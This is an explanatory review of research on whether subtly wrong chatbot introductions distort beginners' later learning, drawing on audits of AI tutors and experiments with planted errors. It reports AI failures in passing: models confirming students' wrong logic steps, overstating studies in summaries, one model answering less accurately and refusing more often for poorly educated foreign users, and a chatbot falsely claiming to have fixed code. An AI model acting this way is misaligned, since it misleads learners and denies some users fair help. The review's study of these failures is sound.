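# Learning a new field from a language model: can a subtly wrong introduction damage later understanding?

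## The worry, the reply, and what lasting harm would require

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. It answers a question by computing which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating this until the answer is complete. Many people now use chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for a first account of a subject they know nothing about. The answers tend to read like competent encyclopedia articles. People disagree about whether learners simply correct subtle mistakes in these first accounts later, or whether the mistakes distort what they learn afterwards.

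A model's answers can be wrong because nothing in the basic procedure checks them against the facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average by guessing, so developers who tune models to do well on such tests get models that guess. Human ratings also encourage guessing, because developers adjust trained models towards answers that raters like, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in a review of the causes of hallucination that raters also prefer answers that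 agree with them.

The same review cites a proof that every language model must make a false statement on some possible input. The proof is of little use to a beginner because it doesn't establish how often models make errors on introductory questions.

### The worry

A beginner lacks the knowledge needed to check an introduction. The main warning in *Chat Agents* (2026), a post from the University at Buffalo's computer science department, is that beginners are "the least equipped to identify" gaps in an explanation, and so are the most likely to mistake an incomplete explanation for a complete one. In *Thoughts on Learning from LLMs*, the mathematician Julian Gould notes that people who make pictures with an image generator look over dozens of versions and keep the best parts, but someone who asks a chatbot to teach them a subject "almost necessarily lacks the skill to curate" what comes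 back. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of beginners in machine learning, describes how novices struggle at each stage of a conversation, from asking good questions to picking out the relevant results and verifying them.

The wording of the answer doesn't signal errors either. The writer Baldur Bjarnason, in *Knowledge tech that's subtly wrong is more dangerous*, objects that the errors come in "writing styles we associate with correctness and formality". *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined model-written feedback on statistics exams, shows how much the type of error matters. In some feedback, the model faulted students for writing €0.30 instead of 30 cents, and most students would quickly see through that criticism. In eight other pieces of feedback, it treated an ordinal variable (one whose values have an order, like school grades) as a purely nominal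 one (whose values are only names, like blood groups). The researchers fear that convincing explanations of this sort "'silently' introduce incorrect concepts", and add that students probably do not expect false information in a classroom.

A bad answer becomes a lasting problem when the learner interprets later facts through it. A teacher who posts on the social network Mastodon as jonny says that repairing the damage means going back through assumptions the student may not know they hold, which can be painful and embarrassing. In jonny's account, the mistaken picture often starts with the student. A human teacher can tell from the wording of a question that the student has misunderstood something, and can address that before answering. A chatbot tends to answer the question as asked, which confirms the mistaken belief behind it.

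If all of this is right, further study does not repair the damage by itself, because a person can interpret ten correct sources using a wrong first account and think they all fit it.

### The reply

Every learner starts from simplifications and revises them. Children learn that they cannot take five from three, then learn about negative numbers a few years later. Physics students learn Newton's mechanics before relativity. Gould himself quotes the mathematician Ravi Vakil, who noticed that students at research talks start using words in correct sentences before they know what they mean, and learn the meanings later. Vakil thinks nobody could learn mathematics any other way, because there is too much of it to master one topic at a time.

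Books and teachers make mistakes too. The programmer Ned Batchelder, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, answers the objection that AI can be wrong with "Yes, and so can the internet in general". Simon Willison, also a programmer, went further in an August 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News. The user gamblor956 had claimed that people who look deeper find most of what AI told them "completely wrong". Willison, posting as simonw, replied that even this would not matter much to a dedicated self-taught learner, who builds an understanding from many flawed sources anyway. He added that an unreliable teacher might even help by forcing the learner to think critically. Another user, JimDabell, rejected gamblor956's premise, saying that chatbots reliably explain mainstream material at beginner level.

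In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda gives similar advice to newcomers to his field, which studies the internal workings of AI models. He writes that while language models "struggle to beat experts, they often beat novices". In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he called it a mistake to enter a field without them, but he also warned against using them blindly. In the guide, he tells learners to paste the relevant paper into the conversation and to compare two answers. A learner who follows this advice does some of the checking that the worried writers think beginners cannot do.

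The best argument on this side is in *How I use LLMs to learn new subjects* (2025), by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, because it gives a reason why the basics should be the safest part. In his experience, models invent details on which nothing else depends. If asked which books defined a movement in philosophy, a model will very probably give the right titles, since they connect to many other things in its training text, but it may well make up the books' ISBNs. More of a field's facts depend on its general picture than on anything else, so if Goedecke is right, a model should get that picture right even where it gets details wrong.

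On some subjects, though, most of what people have written repeats a popular mistake, and this argument implies that a model's general picture will repeat it too. Aaron Ross Powell, in *AI chatbots as learning tools*, likens the model's procedure to asking "What do most sources say about this?" He tests chatbots on Buddhist philosophy, which he knows well. On basic questions, he finds their answers as good as many short introductions by human writers. A few questions further in, they state minority positions as settled or present one tradition's view as the view of Buddhism as a whole. An early error also stays in the conversation and shapes later answers. Goedecke agrees about this danger and advises starting a fresh conversation, but that only helps a learner who suspects the error.

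Powell and the Buffalo post both urge caution, but they recommend opposite orders. Powell would start with the chatbot and switch to human experts for anything deeper than an encyclopedia article. The Buffalo post recommends building a first understanding from human-made sources and only then using the chatbot to refine it. They disagree about whether chatbots are reliable on the basics, and personal experience is a poor way to settle that, especially as models change so fast. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning in language models, points out that many published tests cover models that have since been replaced.

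Willison's defence has a different weak point, which is that it relies on later sources to correct the first one. The worried side doubts that they will, and neither side in these exchanges offers evidence on the question.

### Wrong facts, simplifications and wrong framings

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "wrong" for several different things. Statistics supplies an example of each.

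A chatbot might tell a learner that researchers conventionally call a result significant at the 7% level, when the usual figure is 5%. One correct sentence fixes this factual error without disturbing anything else the learner knows.

A *simplification* leaves out or alters detail to help a beginner, and it may be strictly false. One example is "The p-value measures how surprising your data would be if there were no real effect." In full, the p-value is the probability, under a particular statistical model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. A student who later learns the full definition can keep most of the short version and add to it. Some philosophers defend even plainly false simplifications as a route to understanding.

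A *framing* is an account of a field's central objects and how they relate, which the learner uses to interpret later facts. A framing can be wrong without containing a false sentence. Gould's complaints are mostly about framing. Chatbots that had stored his interests kept explaining new subjects in terms of them. Even the real links were inessential, and he wanted to learn "how practitioners think about X". He also got long lists of topics in haphazard order, with the foundations at the bottom or missing. He says better prompts and instructions reduced the unwanted links by 90%, but he knew enough to notice that something was wrong.

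A *misconception* is an idea that conflicts with the accepted account, such as the belief that a p-value is the probability that the finding is false. A teacher has to displace that belief as well as supply the right idea, whereas a student who has never heard of p-values only has a gap in knowledge to fill.

These categories overlap. Newton's mechanics is both a simplification of modern physics and a framing. Most physicists who started with it outgrew it, so falsehood alone doesn't make a first account harmful.

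### Four steps

For the worry to come true, four things have to happen to the same learner:

1. The model gives a wrong framing.
2. The learner does not notice.
3. The learner adopts it.
4. It survives later correct teaching and distorts what is learned.

Each of these conditions can fail. Goedecke and JimDabell deny that the model often frames a mainstream subject wrongly. Willison expects a careful learner to notice a wrong framing, or at least to recover from it. A learner may also forget the framing rather than adopt it. In *Learning with LLMs*, a researcher who blogs as jwuphysics writes that new concepts "easily fizzle out" at the earliest stage, and is content for a learner to take a first definition from a textbook, Wikipedia or a chatbot. The researcher also warns that a model's easy summary can leave people with a shallow understanding that feels complete, which would make them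 less likely to look for mistakes.

The probability of lasting harm is the product of the probabilities of each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a wrong framing in 10% of introductions, 80% of the learners who receive one miss the error, 80% of those adopt the framing, and in a quarter of those cases it outlasts correct teaching. Then 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.016, or 16 learners in every 1,000, would be left with the wrong framing. If any one of the four figures is close to zero, so is the total. An experiment showing that learners overlook a chatbot's mistakes therefore cannot establish lasting harm on its own. Someone who never studies the subject again may keep a false belief for life, but that is ordinary misinformation, and the worry here is about people who go on learning.

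Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the steps are related. A framing that fits everything the learner sees in the first weeks is harder to notice, easier to adopt, and better established by the time the learner encounters a conflicting fact.

### A framing that works until it fails

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a learner that "significant at 5%" means there is at most a 5% chance that the finding is a false alarm. Nothing shows that current models routinely give this explanation, but *Beyond Accuracy* describes models as still prone to errors in statistical interpretation. People made this mistake long before chatbots existed, and *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* calls it a common assumption among researchers.

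The 5% actually describes something else. It is the share of tests that come out significant when there is no real effect to find. The learner wants to know the share of significant findings that are false, and that depends on two further quantities: how many of the tested hypotheses are true, and the power of the tests, meaning the chance that a test detects an effect that does exist. If a share *t* of the hypotheses is true and power is 80%, the false share of significant findings is

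0.05 × (1 − *t*) ÷ [0.05 × (1 − *t*) + 0.80 × *t*].

For 1,000 hypotheses the counts come out as follows.

| True hypotheses | Power | Correct significant findings | False positives | False share of significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 25 | about 6% |
| 400 | 80% | 320 | 30 | about 9% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 0 | any | 0 | 50 | 100% |

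When half the hypotheses are true, the learner's framing looks right, because about 6% of significant results are false and few people would see a problem in the difference between that and 5%. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* calculates that the false share really is 5% once about 55% of hypotheses are true. Early exercises are even less likely to expose the mistake. In a typical one, the student computes a p-value, compares it with 0.05 and reports whether the result is significant, and gets full marks whatever they believe the 5% means.

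When true hypotheses are rare, far more than 5% of significant findings can be false. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagines a laboratory testing many candidate drugs, of which a tenth work, and finds that 36% of the significant findings are false. If the candidates are homeopathic remedies identical to the placebo, all the significant findings are false. The *Counterview* disputes that a tenth is a realistic figure for biomedical research. A student with the correct framing can follow that argument and take a side, but one who thinks 5% is the chance that a significant finding is false cannot see what the argument is about, because that account leaves out the share of true hypotheses.

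The same student will also misread other correct lessons. If they hear that many published results fail when other laboratories repeat them, they may conclude that the original researchers must have cheated, because they believe honest work should fail only one time in twenty. They will think a lecture on statistical power is only about not missing discoveries, and won't see that power also bears on whether the discoveries already made are real.

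A teacher may eventually show the student the row with 80 correct findings and 45 false ones. If the student then sees that the 5% was a share of the wrong group, the chatbot's explanation has caused some confusion and perhaps wasted an hour. The framing survives correct teaching only if the student instead decides that drug research is a special case and keeps reading 5% as the chance of error everywhere else.

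## Audits of what language models tell beginners

A chatbot can leave a learner with the wrong idea of statistical significance only if it first gives them that idea or confirms it. Researchers test this step, the first of the four, with audits, in which they collect models' answers and mark them. Most audits involve no learners, so they cannot test the other three steps.

### How an audit works

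In an audit, researchers give one or more models a fixed set of questions or tasks. Markers then compare each answer with a standard, such as an expert's solution or the article that the model had to summarise. The error rate is the share of answers that fall short. Good audits mark human writing in the same way, so that a beginner can tell whether a textbook would have been more accurate than the model.

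An audit's result depends heavily on how the researchers choose the questions and mark the answers. Some audits keep only questions that models have already got wrong, which pushes the error rate above what an ordinary user would see. Expert marking is slow, so many audits have another language model mark the answers and people check a sample.

### Exam scores and explanations

Developers usually advertise a model's knowledge with scores on exam questions. Most of these scores count only the final answer, but a learner reads everything before it too. *Beyond Final Answers* tested several ChatGPT models on college algebra and found that 85.5% of their final answers were right. Testing whether the same models could teach algebra required a second study, in which people played students and the researchers judged the quality of the help they got. *TutorGym* (2025) connected four 2024 models to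 existing tutoring software and had them mark students' work step by step. None of them recognised wrong steps more often than chance, and their accuracy was far below many published results on final answers.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or made no physical sense.

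A model can answer a direct question correctly and still mislead a reader on the same point. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers that a 2026 conference had just accepted and kept those papers out of the models' searches, so that as far as the models could tell, nobody had answered the questions. When Zyskind asked for a yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but in ordinary answers to a researcher it said so plainly only 8% of the time. The ordinary answers tended to concede that the question was open but describe most of the work as already done in earlier papers.

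All six systems in the main test showed this gap, which ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points. In a comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions better but had larger gaps. The effect on readers may be modest. When Zyskind had other models play the reader, they usually still recognised the question as open. But 84% of them advised the researcher to explain what the project would add, compared with 23% after a plain answer.

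Zyskind then built new answers from each model's own yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the papers it had cited. Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%. So the model could produce the correct information, and the fault lay in how it put together an ordinary explanation. Zyskind studied researchers' questions, so the size of the gap for beginners' questions is unknown.

### Easy questions, asked many times

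Goedecke expects models to be safest on the basics. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested current models on puzzles, sums and picture questions that most people find easy. These questions test how consistently a model performs on tasks that need no special knowledge, not how well it introduces a subject.

The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of one task that differ in names, order or layout. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. They then calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 86%.

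Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models got all 16 right in 83% to 97% of the families that contain only text. Even these figures understate the models' reliability in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People without tools got 91% of the original versions right.

The pattern of a model's errors matters to a learner as well as their number. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. It got 16 tries in a row right 92% of the time, compared with the 70% or so (0.978¹⁶) expected if its mistakes fell at random, so its mistakes must cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and the other half came from questions that it sometimes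 got right.

Asking a model the same question again exposes only some of its errors. Rewording the question should expose more, because when one of the 12 best models failed on any of a question's four versions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time.

Pardos and Bhandari found the same two kinds of error in a much older model in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help …* (2024). They had the ChatGPT of the time write worked solutions as hints for algebra and statistics problems, and the hints for 32% of the problems failed their quality checks. They then had the model solve each problem repeatedly and kept its most common answer. This cut the failures to nearly zero in algebra, but the hints for 13% of the statistics problems still failed. Keeping the most common answer removes a mistake only if the model usually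 gets the problem right, so the remaining statistics errors were probably ones it made consistently.

### Marking a beginner's work

A chatbot can also approve a wrong framing that the learner already has, which is what worried jonny. Audits of models as tutors come closest to testing this. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* found errors in 7% of the pieces of feedback a model gave on statistics exams. Of the 167 errors, 137 were in replies to students who had answered wrongly and so most needed a correct explanation. Some errors recurred. In 30 cases, the model assumed the wrong scale for the independent variable in a regression. In another task, it printed the right formula from the official solution but then explained a different method, which began by calculating expected values. A student could copy that formula and get full marks next time while misunderstanding what it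 does.

*The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025) also identified explaining why as a weak point. The researchers picked the best of four models and had it write hints for 1,050 situations students had reached while working on logic proofs. Three quarters of the hints were accurate. Expert raters found them clear and consistent, but rated them lower on explaining the reason for each hint and how it fit into the larger proof.

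*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit in propositional logic, which studies how statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "if" follow from one another. A computer can list every valid step in a proof, so steps can be checked without human judgment. The researchers took 516 unfinished proofs from the records of a university course's tutoring software. Each of seven models played a student and proposed the next step, then played the tutor and commented on it. The tutor worked under three conditions, which differed in how much help it got from an expert's solution and from earlier feedback. This produced 10,836 pairs of a step and a comment (516 × 7 × 3).

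The tutor had to decide whether each step was the best one, valid but roundabout, or wrong. All seven models nearly always recognised the best steps, but they did much worse on the roundabout and wrong ones.

| Model | Wrong steps accepted as valid | Valid but roundabout steps rejected as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 39% |
| o3 | 30% | 41% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 28% | 55% |
| Mistral Large | 54% | 26% |
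| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (fewer than 50 cases) | 6% | 91% |

Showing the tutor more of the expert's solution made almost no difference. In one case, the student claimed that the contrapositive of "if not B, then not N" was "if B, then not N". The contrapositive of a statement swaps its two halves and negates both, so the right answer was "if N, then B". The tutor still praised the student for recognising the contrapositive. A real student would have come away believing that the tutor had confirmed their wrong idea of a basic tool of logic.

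The rates in the table probably overstate the danger. Each model marked steps it had proposed as the student, so as the tutor it was likely to accept its own mistakes. No real students took part, and stronger models have since replaced all seven. Still, the audit shows that a model can be almost perfect at confirming correct work but poor at spotting errors, a difference that an average accuracy score would hide.

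*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested tutoring in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Its headline result is that one type of harm, which concerns learners who trust the tutor too much or come to depend on it, rose from 18% of single replies to 78% of longer conversations. This type has little to do with false content, and neither do several of the others. For example, the researchers count it as harm if a student asks "Is x = 2?" and the tutor replies with the full correct solution, because the student no longer has to work anything out.

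Hazra and colleagues count misleading content separately. The ten openly available models, most of them from 2024, gave misleading content in 61% of single replies and 12% of conversations. GPT-5-mini, the most recent model in the study, did so in 4% to 12% of single replies, depending on the subject, and in 0% to 6% of conversations. The researchers used three other models to mark the results. They designed the questions to provoke failures, so an ordinary learner would probably meet fewer.

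An AI language tutor can give a learner the wrong overall picture even when every correction it makes is right. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) presents part of L2-Bench, a set of tests for AI systems that teach languages. It describes typical failures without giving error rates. In one, the system corrects grammar but ignores whether the wording suits the occasion. A job application, for example, can be grammatically perfect but far too casual. A learner who gets only grammar corrections may come to think that good English just means correct grammar.

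The researchers also worry that a tutor will confidently misdiagnose a student's mistake. A student who writes the wrong past form of a verb may not know the form, or may have misunderstood what the context requires. These problems need different explanations, and a tutor that picks the wrong one can strengthen the misunderstanding. According to Knight and colleagues, even teachers often struggle to detect such misdiagnoses.

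### Claims broader than the evidence

Learners also ask chatbots to summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that went further than the original's. A summary can go further by extending a finding about the patients in a trial to patients in general, changing "the drug lowered blood sugar" to "the drug lowers blood sugar", or turning a finding into a recommendation.

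Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort, while 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts did. When the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into the claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

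The models differed a great deal. Summaries by Claude models were not significantly broader than the originals, while several newer models from other companies did worse than their predecessors. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, also reduced the problem. At zero, broad conclusions were 76% less likely than at a typical setting, but many chatbots don't let users change the temperature.

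Medical experts did better on this task. Their short digests of new articles for NEJM Journal Watch were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' digests. This is a demanding comparison because these experts write for other experts, and a university press office might have done worse.

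These summaries may not all be wrong. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether something is a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true, and they accept that general statements can make science easier to understand. "The drug lowers blood sugar" may be the simplification a beginner needs if other studies support it.

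Two later studies suggest why models lean towards broad claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated general, unqualified statements of results more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, while the human participants clearly did not. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model and found that, in some fields, it rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. Chatbots often have to rely on the abstract because they cannot access the full text.

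Current models still overstate what papers show. In Zyskind's study, models claimed 43 times that an existing paper had answered, or nearly answered, one of the new research questions. Of those claims, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked the papers separately.

A learner who meets a whole field through summaries that overstate results may conclude that a single study normally settles a question for everyone. That would be a wrong framing of the field, not just a false belief about one result. These audits did not test whether readers draw that conclusion.

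### Who asks, and what the question assumes

A model's accuracy may depend on what it can tell about the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) added short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus got 95.6% of 1,000 science questions right without a biography. It got 91.7% right when the biography described an American with little education, and 69.3% when it described a similar person from Iran. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the same comparison.

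Some of this fall reflects refusals, which the researchers did not count as correct answers. Across the experiments, Claude refused to answer poorly educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with under 4% when it was given no user biography. All the models in the study date from 2024. Lacking schooling also differs from being new to a subject, since a surgeon who asks about statistics for the first time is a beginner too. The result justifies repeating the test with current models and with users who sound new to a subject but not poorly educated.

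A language model asked for a beginner's explanation may not give one. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. People who did not know the intended level identified it correctly for only half of GPT-4's explanations, compared with 79% for a smaller set that the researchers had gathered from websites. They judged most of GPT-4's explanations to be high-school level. These results measure how well an explanation fits its reader, and a badly pitched explanation can still be true.

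Beginners often ask questions that contain mistakes, such as "Why does a p-value of 0.03 mean there is a 3% chance that the finding is false?" In 8% of the wrong answers in the study by Kelly and colleagues, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle after someone had changed a key detail. Powell's account of chatbots would predict the second error, because most sources contain the familiar version of the puzzle.

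These answers made up less than 1% of the study's answers. But few of the questions had a false premise, so this figure doesn't show how often a current model would go along with a beginner's mistake. People also accept false premises. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

### Textbooks as a baseline

Beginners who avoid chatbots have poor alternatives for learning about statistical significance. In *Failing Grade* (2019), Cassidy and colleagues examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89% of those that defined or explained statistical significance did so incorrectly. The most common mistake was to treat the p-value as the probability that a result is due to chance, which is closely related to the misreading of the 5% level.

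Nobody appears to have marked current chatbots' definitions of significance by the same method, and the result is hard to guess. If a model reproduces what most sources contain, it should repeat the textbooks' mistake. But statisticians have published many warnings against that mistake, and a model trained on those warnings could well do better than the average textbook. Even a chatbot that got the definition wrong half the time would be more accurate than the books that Cassidy and colleagues examined, though it would still be a bad teacher.

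The human baseline varies by task. The Journal Watch experts were more careful than the models, but the people who wrote the physics answers for Humanity's Last Exam got about one in six of the reviewed questions wrong. A single comparison therefore can't establish whether chatbots introduce subjects better or worse than people do.

### What marking misses

An error rate counts every error equally. The 7% in the statistics exams includes the trivial complaints about €0.30 as well as the misclassified variables. Only errors that could distort later learning matter for the first step of the worry, and the audits rarely count these separately. Hazra and colleagues list "inconsistent concept framing" among their 48 kinds of risk, but they report it together with four others, such as drifting from the lesson's goals.

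Markers also tend to judge one answer at a time, which can hide a wrong framing. Suppose a chatbot introduces statistics as a collection of tests for telling real effects from chance, and describes each test correctly. An expert marker might find nothing to correct, but a learner could still conclude that a significant result is always a real effect. Experts have trouble noticing this problem because they fill in what the introduction leaves out as they read.

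To find out whether an introduction would mislead beginners later, researchers would have to give it to them, teach them the correct account, and then set problems where the two accounts lead to different answers.

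## Experiments with chatbots that gave learners wrong explanations

A chatbot's mistake does little harm to a learner who spots it, or who ignores it and picks up the right idea elsewhere. To see how often that happens, researchers have deliberately put mistakes into a chatbot's answers and measured what learners did with them. Experiments with these *planted errors* test the second and third steps of the worry, which are whether learners notice a wrong explanation and whether they adopt it. They cannot test the first step, because the researchers decide how often the chatbot is wrong.

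Two such experiments from the 2025 Learning @ Scale conference seem to conflict. In one, learners missed most of the errors and did far worse on practice problems. In the other, learners whose feedback always contained an error still learned more than learners who got no feedback.

### Statistics learners who missed the errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in an online learning environment similar to Coursera's. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines whenever they chose. Every chatbot answer had a button underneath for reporting problems, and the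 researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university, the Stevens Institute of Technology, reports that participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even though they got much more encouragement to check than ordinary users do. Participants who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a control group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered people's self-efficacy, their confidence that they could master the material.

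These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people adopted an error they had missed. If the 15% who reported an error then did as well as the control group, getting about 63% of the problems right, the other 85% must have got about 21% right to bring the overall average down to about 27% (0.15 × 63 + 0.85 × 21 ≈ 27). Since 21% is a third of the control group's score, about two thirds of the people who missed an error and would otherwise have solved the problem failed to solve it. The other third solved it anyway, perhaps with help from the textbook. The estimate counts anyone who noticed an error but didn't report it as having missed it.

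Surveys and interviews helped explain why participants missed so many errors. Some checked an answer only if it clashed with what they already knew. This works well for experts, but beginners may know nothing that conflicts with a wrong answer. It works worst for beginners who have a misconception, because they have no reason to suspect an error that matches it. Other participants, especially those new to a topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better and accepted its answers without checking. Li attributes this partly to the chatbot's eloquent, confident wording. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

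People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English reported fewer of the errors, but accuracy fell most among women and people who knew less about statistics beforehand. The result for women has no obvious explanation. The result for people with less prior knowledge is what those who worry about wrong introductions would predict. Because of it, Li suggested that students might learn the basics first and use the chatbot later, for instance when preparing for a test. The Buffalo post also recommends this order, while Powell recommends the opposite.

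The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that participants were not fully randomly assigned, so differences between the people in each group could account for some of the gap. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, and a gap of 30 points or more would be hard to explain that way. It is less certain what the practice problems measured, because participants could consult the chatbot while solving them. They may have copied some wrong answers from the chat without believing them or remembering them later. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that learners fail to notice errors than that they come to believe them.

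Each error was also a single wrong fact. To take an invented example, a chatbot might tell learners that the median is the most common value in a set of numbers. They would then get questions about medians wrong, but a later teacher could correct the mistake in one sentence.

### Mathematics learners who gained from faulty feedback

Pardos and Bhandari checked ChatGPT's algebra and statistics hints for errors, removed the wrong ones and showed the rest to learners. The broadcaster KQED reported that adults who saw the remaining hints improved by 17% on a short test, compared with less than 12% for adults who saw hints by human tutors. Pardos and Bhandari then worked with two other researchers on a new experiment to test the effect of leaving errors in. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who all worked on twelve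 mathematics problems in an online tutoring system. Three groups got feedback written by a language model, with errors in none of the cases for one group, half for another and all for the third. The fourth group got no feedback.

Everyone answered the same two questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured learning by the improvement. The group whose feedback was always correct and the group whose feedback was always faulty both improved significantly, and both gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always faulty were more confused and spent longer on the problems than those with no feedback.

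Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong, so they spent more time on the feedback and thought harder about the mathematics. The ratings support the first part, since groups that received more errors rated their feedback as less accurate. Learners who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising faulty feedback as inaccurate, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how much people learned. The rest of the explanation is a guess that fits the results. To test it, researchers would have to vary how long people spent on the feedback, or compare learners who spotted the errors with learners who didn't.

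The abstract is inconsistent about how useful learners found faulty feedback. According to one sentence, the group with constant errors rated its feedback more useful than the other two groups did, but a later sentence has usefulness ratings falling as errors increased. The measured improvement does not depend on these ratings.

The group with errors in half its feedback matters most for judging real chatbots, which also mix right and wrong answers. Steinbach and colleagues report significant gains only for the other two feedback groups. If mixed feedback does teach less than constant error, their explanation could account for it, because the correct answers would lead learners to trust the wrong ones. But the four groups averaged only 63 people each. With groups that small, one group's gain can be significant and another's fall just short even when the two are nearly equal, so the lack of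 a reported significant gain is weak evidence that mixed feedback was worse.

Older research on teaching also supports the idea that people can learn from errors. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, point out that students who study and correct a wrong worked solution can end up understanding the material better than students who see only correct ones. In their view, the effect of an error depends on how learners engage with it. But in these exercises, the student's task is to find or fix the mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain statistics has no such task and usually doesn't know there is a mistake.

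Deliberate errors don't reliably help either. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned how a robot should choose its actions. Those who studied faulty examples gave the best response slightly more often on a delayed test than on an immediate one, while a control group did so slightly less often. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59). *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant, acknowledges that a tutor's mistake could teach critical thinking if the student catches it. The assistant's designers still tried to minimize false feedback.

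### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results need not conflict.

| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Introductory statistics | Twelve mathematics problems |
| Source of the errors | Researchers designed them for each topic | A language model produced them |
| Main comparison for faulty help | A chatbot without errors | No feedback |
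| Evidence of noticing | Reports of specific errors | Ratings of accuracy |
| Measure of learning | Practice problems | The same questions before and after |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. Li and colleagues compared faulty help with correct help, whereas the striking result from Steinbach and colleagues comes from comparing faulty help with none. Faulty help can be worse than correct help and still be better than no help. This doesn't explain everything, though, since constant errors seem to have done little damage in the mathematics experiment, while the statistics learners' accuracy fell by more than half.

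The mathematics errors may have been easier to notice because learners can often check school mathematics quickly. If feedback gives *x* = 4 as the solution of 2*x* + 3 = 13, the learner can put 4 back into the equation, get 11 and see the error. A learner cannot check a wrong explanation of what a p-value measures this way, because every calculation still comes out as expected. Rating the accuracy of feedback is also an easier test than reporting errors, because a learner can sense that feedback is unreliable without being able to point to a particular mistake.

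Even an obvious failure may not help a beginner who cannot tell what caused it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes two students who met real errors rather than planted ones. One kept getting an error message while the chatbot claimed to have fixed the problem. The student could see the conflict but couldn't understand the message. The other asked for help with an exercise that contained faulty code. After several failed attempts, the chatbot claimed the code had no faults, implying the exercise had no solution. The researchers point out that a learner in this position may blame the exercise instead of the chatbot.

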